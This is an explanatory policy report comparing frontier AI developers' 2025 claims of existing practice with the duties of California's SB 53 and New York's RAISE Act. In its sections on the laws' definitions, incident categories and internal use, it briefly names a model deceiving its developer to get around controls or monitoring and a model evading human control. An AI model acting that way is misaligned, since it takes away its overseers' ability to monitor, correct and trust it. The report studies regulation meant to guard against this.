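# Frontier AI developers' statements that they already met the requirements of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

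## What the California and New York laws require

California and New York have each passed a law on the risk that the most powerful AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has since taken up the same model in SB 315.

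Lawmakers in both states accepted that major developers were already doing some of what the laws require. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the Legislature finds that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. Several companies described their own practice in similar terms. If they were right, the laws should have required little change from the leading developers, which makes it less clear why some of them opposed the bills.

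The marginal cost of compliance is what a developer spends or gives up only because of the law. A company that would have published its safety plan anyway bears no marginal cost for publishing it.

### What companies published before the laws

A voluntary safety framework is a policy on severe risks that a company publishes without being legally required to. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three differ in detail, but in each the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has them. Also in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16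 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. No regulator could enforce the frameworks or the Seoul commitments, so a company that rewrote its framework or missed the deadline risked little beyond criticism.

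Many developers also release a system card (some call it a model card) with each major model. Unlike the framework, which is a standing policy, a system card is about one model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards are in place.

### Who and what the laws cover

Both laws cover the same group of companies, defined by training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by further training an older model. Anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward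 Google DeepMind's total.

Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. Neither statute names a company. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to advise the Legislature on whether the definitions still identify the developers at the frontier.

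The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
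- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition explicitly excludes information available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activities, and a fall in a company's share price. Its threshold for harm is also high enough to exclude a chatbot harming one user and ordinary copyright infringement.

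### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's central duty is for a large developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, and implement and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from its own internal use of its models. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it chooses the approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the month of the signing, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

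As a result, a developer with a thin framework may well comply, while one with a demanding framework takes on more legal exposure, because the state can sue it for breaking its own commitments. A developer may loosen its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. Under the law, even a company whose existing policy covered all ten topics can no longer quietly drop a promise.

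Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework. A system card that contains these items satisfies the requirement, so companies that already wrote thorough system cards did not have to create a new kind of document.

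Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The list of reportable events is short:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
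- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require a report.

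Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries and the incident reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how well a company is doing.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. An older California law still protects employees generally when they report violations. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If the employee shows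 in court that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Publishing a framework or a system card would not have met these administrative duties.

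Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. One maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, though a company could commit several violations.

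SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's implementation, says this approach empowers government bodies to check what the industry claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues instead that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Although ARI was arguing for something stronger, the statute supports its point about verification. The state receives reports and can sue over them, but the act does not give an agency the power to inspect a model or order an audit.

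### Where New York differs

New York's final text copies most of California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The laws differ mostly in how developers deal with the state.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
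| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another the developer specifies | Three months, or another the state agrees to |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Required of large developers |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

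New York's 72-hour deadline can start running before a developer has decided that an incident took place, because it is enough for the developer to know facts that would support a reasonable belief that one did. A company with a slow internal review could comfortably meet California's longer deadline and still miss New York's.

California has no counterpart to New York's disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, which it must renew every two years, or sooner if the details change. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Each large developer also pays a share of the cost of running the new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services.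 The filing requirement resembles a license on paper, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

The office can also write rules, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. That makes the eventual burden of New York's law harder to estimate from the statute. The wording also differs slightly. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each framework topic, while California's uses "approaches". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the different verb may have no practical effect, though it could suggest more interest in what companies actually do. Much will depend on what the office accepts. For now Davis Polk, another law firm, advises developers to reuse the procedures they built for California, which suggests that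 developers already complying with SB 53 will find the second law takes less work than the first.

The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Neither limit is likely to matter for a company that sells a model nationwide.

### What is in force in December 2026

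SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, so it has bound developers for eleven months. There is no official tally of incidents yet. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual reports from January 2027. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November. These plans came after the 2025 debate over SB 53, so companies' statements from that time were not about them.

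Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final version, with the amendments she had agreed with legislators, on 27 March 2026. Its duties do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Before that date a developer cannot violate the act, and a company that says it already does what New York requires is comparing its current practice with future duties.

Preparations are well along, though. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office, DIGIT, had hired Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE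 Act* (2026).

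## What the companies said about their existing practice

No developer appears to have said before SB 53 passed that it met every duty in the bill, though several people described the bill as close to what leading developers already did. Anthropic came closest in September 2025, when it wrote that the bill's requirements would formalize practices it already followed. OpenAI argued instead that a European code it intended to sign contained similar requirements. Most statements about Google, Meta and Microsoft came from Anthropic and the bills' supporters.

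The bills changed a good deal during 2025, so the date of each statement matters. According to Encode AI, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, the bill had no transparency requirement for the largest developers until July, when its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments to add one. Legislators then narrowed the bill in early September. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June in a stricter form than the one Hochul signed and companies welcomed in December. Anyone who said in June that RAISE was close to existing practice was therefore describing the stricter version.

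### Anthropic

Anthropic or its chief executive compared proposed rules with existing practice at least five times in 2025. In March, the working group that Newsom had appointed released a draft of its report on frontier AI. Anthropic replied that many of the recommendations "already reflect industry best practices which Anthropic adheres to". It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, the test results it published with each major model, and its use of outside testers. It said many other frontier companies had similar practices, but that no law required a company to have a safety policy, describe it publicly or document its tests, "and therefore not all companies do". At the time, SB 53 did not yet contain the duties that grew out of the recommendations.

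Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June. Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, and Amodei wanted federal transparency rules instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said that three labs already published safety policies of this kind voluntarily. He was comparing current practice with a possible federal standard, so his statement is little evidence of how close either state bill was to that practice.

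A month later, on 7 July, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out Anthropic's proposal in detail. It called for a legal duty to publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how a developer assesses and reduces severe risks. Anthropic described the framework as "akin to" its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which it said had "already implemented similar approaches". It made this comparison only for the framework. Anthropic also proposed requiring developers to publish a system card for each model and making it illegal to lie about compliance with the framework. It did not propose a duty to report incidents or to send the government summaries of risk from internal use, both of which SB 53 now requires.

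The best-known statement is Anthropic's (2025) endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September. The company listed the bill's main duties: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protections, with penalties for breaking the commitments in a framework. It wrote that these requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

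Read literally, that sentence covers the whole list, but Anthropic offered evidence for only the first two items. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It gave no example of an existing practice that matched the internal-use summaries or the whistleblower rules. It also could not have been filing incident reports under the bill's procedure, because the bill itself required the state to set up the system for receiving them.

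Anthropic was also endorsing a bill that legislators had amended three days earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they had by then removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. They had also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. All three changes reduced what a developer had to add to its existing practice. The September statement is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic's practice compared with the version before the Legislature in the summer.

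Some of the resemblance was deliberate. Anthropic had proposed a standard modeled partly on its own policy, then worked on a bill that took a similar approach. After Newsom signed it, Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, said Anthropic was proud to have worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards", KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported. A company that helps shape a bill is likely to find its requirements familiar, so Anthropic's involvement makes it easier to believe that the bill suited Anthropic, but not that it suited other developers equally well.

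Anthropic made a more qualified claim in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It wrote that much of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a new document published for the law, "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". This wording allows that some of the document was new and suggests that the older practices had changed. The company said it would use the new framework to comply with the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

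A company may have needed a second document because the first fell short of the law, but it may also have wanted to keep its more ambitious promises out of its frontier AI framework, where the state can enforce them. Anthropic explained that its voluntary policy would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the legal requirements or differed from them.

In a *CEO Speaker Series* interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also said that other companies had adopted policies like Anthropic's within months of the first one. He then contrasted Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments with the behavior of "some of the other companies". If he was right, a company can have a policy similar to Anthropic's and follow it less faithfully, so "similar approaches" is a weaker endorsement of the other labs than it appears.

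By June 2026, Amodei believed that the risks were clear and transparency was no longer enough, and he wanted more binding regulation. He said Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could inform more targeted rules once the risks became clearer. By his account, Anthropic never meant the 2025 laws to require much beyond disclosure.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main statement is a letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, dated 11 August 2025 and titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had just become the first US company to announce that it intended to sign the EU Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. He said the Code "already creates requirements similar to many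 being contemplated in California".

Lehane compared the Code with Californian proposals in general, without naming SB 53, and said it was similar to many of the proposed requirements. More importantly, he was describing what the Code requires of companies rather than what OpenAI was doing that August. He did not cite the company's Preparedness Framework or system cards, which would have been the obvious evidence of existing practice. He wrote in the letter that OpenAI intended to sign the Code, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in a post the next day that it had signed.

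Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to working with one such agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models for capabilities relevant to national security. Under Lehane's proposal, an agreement with CAISI would have been enough even if it did not require the company to publish anything. Lehane did not suggest how California could check whether companies that signed the Code were following it.

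The rest of the letter dealt largely with the burden of inconsistent state rules and competition with China. In its post, OpenAI also asked the state to exempt startups from duplicative rules, arguing that large firms could absorb the compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not. This implies OpenAI expected state rules to cost large firms something.

*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, later described a difference that weakens the comparison with Europe. It states that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU AI Act, while SB 53 requires less detail but makes companies publish it. If that is right, a developer could comply fully with the European rules without publishing anything that would satisfy California's. The gap was smaller for OpenAI, which already published a framework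 and system cards. But it published them voluntarily, so they do not help show that the Code and the California proposals were alike.

The enacted law contains a much narrower version of what Lehane asked for. In AGORA's copy of the text, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state will treat it as complying with the incident-reporting rules to the extent that it does. A developer that then fails to meet the federal standard violates the California law. The provision does not extend to the EU Code, and it offers no alternative way to meet the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. It also requires a developer to meet the other standard, whereas Lehane's proposal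 depended on signing up to it.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

No comparable first-hand statement has surfaced from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI, though one may exist. Most available accounts of these companies' existing practice come from other people.

The most specific claims about Google came from a competitor, Anthropic, which named Google DeepMind in both July and September as a lab with an approach similar to its own. Wiener's office and Encode AI listed Google among the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both said that they supported "responsible regulation" but had not endorsed SB 53. Such general support does not show what either company's practice was.

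Microsoft was also on Anthropic's lists. On 21 August 2025, the two sponsors of New York's RAISE bill, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, responded to the news that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers would adhere to the EU Code. They argued for their bill by saying the decision disproved the claim that advanced developers could not follow safeguards like those in RAISE (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). This is a reasonable argument that such safeguards are feasible, but it doesn't show that any of the companies was already doing what RAISE required, since a company can sign a code first and change its practice afterwards.

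Wiener's office named four companies, including Meta, but Anthropic left Meta out of its examples. Neither mentioned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both lists were only examples, so the omissions prove little about Meta or xAI, but they do mean that phrases like "many other frontier AI companies" are supported by the same three or four names.

### Reactions after the governors signed

Some of the companies' strongest praise came only after the bills had become law, and it was about the laws, not their own conduct. When Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. OpenAI was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). OpenAI's spokesperson added the condition "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE,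 2025).

Lima-Strong, citing Politico, noted that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill. They had not publicly opposed it either, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, although tech lobbying groups had. A company that stayed out of the public fight has little to gain by attacking the law once the governor has signed it, so these remarks are very weak evidence of how much of the law the two companies were already following.

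Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for RAISE in remarks to the New York Times that December. Lehane still preferred a single national standard, but he called the combination of New York's and California's laws "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic's Clark had objected to RAISE earlier in the year. By December, the bill's text closely tracked California's, and both companies would have to comply with SB 53 in less than two weeks. Their support is some evidence that New York's law added little to California's, but much weaker evidence that either law was close to what companies had done voluntarily.

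### What the bills' supporters said

The Legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks. This finding is narrower than many of the statements made in support of the bill because it covers only the frameworks. In the next finding, the Legislature described timely incident reporting as essential but did not suggest that anyone was already doing it. The Assembly committee's September analysis noted that system cards varied widely in detail and depth between developers, which could give the false impression that some models were safer than others. Most leading developers appear to have published something, but readers could not easily compare one company's account with another's.

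Wiener's office went further, saying that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. The office was right that the companies had made such promises, though that is easier to establish than what they did in practice. In the same press release, it also presented part of the bill as new, citing a "world-first requirement" that developers disclose incidents in which a model dangerously deceives them.

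Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, was less careful. After describing the bill's requirements for transparency, incident reporting to the state and whistleblower protection, it wrote that "these provisions codify voluntary commitments already made by leading AI companies". However, no voluntary commitment seems to have covered reporting incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

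In New York, the sponsors' claims also varied in strength. When the Senate passed RAISE on 12 June 2025, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, said only that many major companies had voluntarily committed to create safety plans and that no law required them to. Bores made a stronger claim, which Rinehart (2025), a critic of the bill, quoted on 11 June in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Bores wrote that RAISE "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. He said its purpose was to ensure that no company had an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its safety plan.

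The bill at that time required more than SB 53 does. A developer's policy had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if carried out, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Developers also could not release a model if their own tests found that it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Bores had some reason to think that companies had accepted this in principle, since the signatories of the Seoul commitments had made a similar promise, but that does not show that "the vast majority" of AI companies were acting on such a promise.

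Bores himself seems to have doubted that most companies would barely have to change. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece he wrote after Newsom had signed SB 53, he accused leading companies of failing to meet voluntary commitments and undercutting each other on safety to ship faster. He also compared RAISE with New York's cybersecurity rules, which he said had "formalized what responsible companies already do". These views are consistent if RAISE matched what companies had promised and what the better ones did.

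The drafting history also suggests that developers thought the details of the bill mattered. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), Bores said he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and received edits on that and later versions. Companies can have good reasons to edit a bill they could already comply with, since a vague definition may cause trouble later.

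Outside observers made similar comparisons, sometimes more cautiously. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concluded that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". "Claim" is accurate, because much of the evidence for these practices then came from the companies themselves.

### Four different claims

The statements from companies and sponsors contain four claims that are easy to run together. They call for different evidence.

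| Claim | Who made it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| We do this | Anthropic, throughout 2025 | Documents published before the law, and records of what staff did |
| Others do this | Anthropic; the bills' sponsors | The other companies' documents and records |
| We are bound by something similar | Lehane, for OpenAI | The text of the EU Code and of any federal agreement |
| We now comply | Anthropic, in part, in December 2025; OpenAI in 2026, answering an alleged violation | The law's duties set against current conduct |

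Anthropic's claim to have published a safety policy and system cards before SB 53 is easy to check because the documents are public. The company's own account matters more, but is harder to test, on internal matters such as whether staff followed the policy when a release was running late, since a company usually knows its own practice better than outsiders do.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. After Amodei's June essay, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that people should be skeptical when the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, because the firm would face less competition. This is a fair reason to question Anthropic's motives, but it does less to undermine the claim about its practice, since a law can only favor Anthropic in this way if Anthropic finds it easier to follow than its rivals do. SB 53 also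 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so it is poorly suited to keeping startups out.

Claims about other companies deserve more suspicion. Anthropic can read Google DeepMind's published policy, as anyone can, but has no special knowledge of whether Google follows it. Anthropic and the bill's sponsors also wanted the bill to pass, and a bill looks less controversial if the whole industry is said to meet its requirements already. Amodei's remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations show how the emphasis can shift when the subject is Anthropic's own record. The safest use of these statements is as a guide to which documents to read.

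OpenAI had the most direct interest in being believed, because it was asking for relief from state requirements on the grounds that the EU Code was similar to them. Its letter is good evidence that it intended to sign the Code, but establishing whether the Code resembles SB 53 requires comparing the two texts. The claim could matter a great deal for the law's marginal cost, because any work the Code already required of OpenAI belongs in the baseline (what the company would have done without SB 53), even if OpenAI had never done it voluntarily. Anthropic's argument instead depends on a company continuing to do what it chose to do, and Anthropic itself warned that competition might tempt labs to stop.

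A claim of present compliance carries some legal risk that the earlier statements did not, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements now applies to it. That gives companies a reason to be careful, though a weaker one if ARI is right about the lack of verification. Even if the claim is true, readers can't tell from it whether the company has been doing the same thing since 2023 or started the month before the law took effect.

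## Legal duties compared with the companies' earlier documents

When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published much of what the law requires them to publish. But they had little equivalent to the material it requires them to send to the state, and no official could fine them for ignoring their own policies. Anthropic's claim that the bill would formalize existing practice is therefore well supported for safety frameworks and system cards, but less so for the rest of the bill.

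Companies kept revising these documents, so the comparison depends on the version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison table from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the versions in force that autumn:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, dated 14 May 2025;
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, dated 15 April;
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, dated 22 September;
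- Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1, dated 14 July;
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their documents before the July amendments to SB 53, so neither could have tailored its document to the final bill. xAI published in August, when the amended text was public, and Google published its version a week before the signing. Those two documents are weaker evidence of what the companies would have done without a pending law.

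### The duties one by one

The table covers the three leading companies. "Already done" means all three had public documents dealing with the duty. "Partly done" means coverage varied or an important part was missing.

| SB 53 duty | In September 2025 | What the companies had |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Already done | One policy each, on their websites |
| Draw on standards and best practice | Partly done | Ideas borrowed from each other; few mature standards to follow |
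| Set capability thresholds | Already done, with gaps | Thresholds for some of the hazards in the law |
| Apply mitigations | Already done | Safeguards tied to thresholds, some only in outline |
| Review safety before release or extensive internal use | Partly done | Reviews before release; less on internal use |
| Use outside assessors | Partly done | Outside testing, largely at the company's discretion |
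| Say when the framework and model reports need updating | Partly done | Regular revisions, but uneven criteria |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Already done | Descriptions of security measures or goals |
| Respond to critical safety incidents | Partly done | General procedures, not built around the law's four categories |
| Set up internal governance | Partly done | Most detail from Anthropic |
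| Manage risk from internal use | Partly done | Different triggers and safeguards at each company |
| Review the framework every year | Partly done | Frequent revisions at Anthropic and Google; 16 months between OpenAI's first two versions |
| Justify material changes within 30 days | Partly done | Public explanations, but no legal deadline |
| Publish a transparency report with each model | Already done for most major models | System cards or model cards |
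| Explain redactions and keep the originals for five years | New | No equivalent legal duty |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New | No state reporting system |
| Send the state internal-use summaries | New | No state reporting system |
| Run an anonymous staff channel with monthly updates | Partly done | A channel at Anthropic, without the law's full procedure |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | New as a specific duty | General laws against deception |
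| Follow the framework or face penalties | New | Criticism as the main sanction |

In most of the "partly done" entries, a company had addressed the subject but not everything the statute requires on it. The amount of work left varies by row.

### Capability thresholds

The companies' claim that they already met the requirements was strongest on thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. The nine included those of Meta and xAI, which had weaker reputations for safety.

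One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, was reached if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

The companies' thresholds did not all cover the risks named in the law, though. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities in September 2025. Williams and Freund note that it had only placed them under "active assessment". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, but it had no tracked category for nuclear or radiological weapons, which the law also covers. Google had thresholds for cyberattacks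 and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether these omissions would have broken the law. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company could argue that it had judged a hazard too remote to need one. That argument would be easier to make for nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, where models were already improving quickly.

### Risk from internal use

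The companies' policies varied much more in how they covered the companies' own use of unreleased models. Staff may work with a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic was using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A system card published on the day of the announcement comes too late to inform anyone about the risks in the preceding weeks.

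All three companies had given the problem some thought. Google's version 3.0 offered example mitigations for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's framework required safeguards to withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models. Anthropic's affirmative case would have addressed some of the same issues, but only after a model had reached the research threshold. None of this was a regular account of how a company was using its most capable models and why that was safe.

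Anthropic came closer to that in February 2026, when it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that Anthropic decides pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund think the reports' contents look broadly consistent with the summaries SB 53 requires, and they knew of no other frontier company doing this in a structured way. The practice began after the law took effect, so it can't support a claim about 2025.

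Until regulators or courts say more, a developer could probably comply with a much shorter internal-use report than two groups of researchers have recommended. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to what these reports should contain because the laws leave developers so much discretion. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on the specific information companies should give, and proposed that they cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards and who is in charge.

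### Justifying changes

Before the law, the three companies usually explained major revisions, but nothing required them to do so within 30 days. Anthropic kept the most systematic record, a changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that goes back to the first version of September 2023. OpenAI published an announcement about its April 2025 update. Google issued a press release with each of its first three versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher. It is less clear whether Meta and xAI explained their revisions of summer 2025.

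A company may list its changes without justifying them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for readers to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

Google gave little explanation for its first framework revision under SB 53. The changelog in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists six changes and gives a reason for only one, the stronger security standard. The body of the document does explain what the new risk thresholds are for. However, this was the first version Google released without a press release. Most of the changes appear to strengthen the framework, but SB 53 requires a justification for any material change, even an improvement. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept Google's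 list as a justification.

OpenAI has since promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish changes and justifications for material updates in a changelog within 30 days. This closely follows the statute, including its deadline, and goes further than an occasional blog post because readers will know when to expect the explanation.

### System cards and the transparency report

The companies' release documents needed the fewest changes, because the law accepts a system card as the transparency report. Summarizing catastrophic-risk assessments takes real work, but leading companies were already testing for many of these risks and publishing the results.

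Legislators based the duty on the companies' existing documents, so the leading companies could meet it fairly easily, and the close match between law and practice is weaker evidence of their readiness. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

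Other companies had more to change. According to an article in Lawfare, SB 53 formalizes what "a few" developers, such as Anthropic, already did voluntarily, and compels transparency from developers that had not followed best practices. It gives the example of xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. "A few" fits the evidence better than Anthropic's "many other frontier AI companies", at least for detailed documents about individual models.

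### Duties that a voluntary document could not meet

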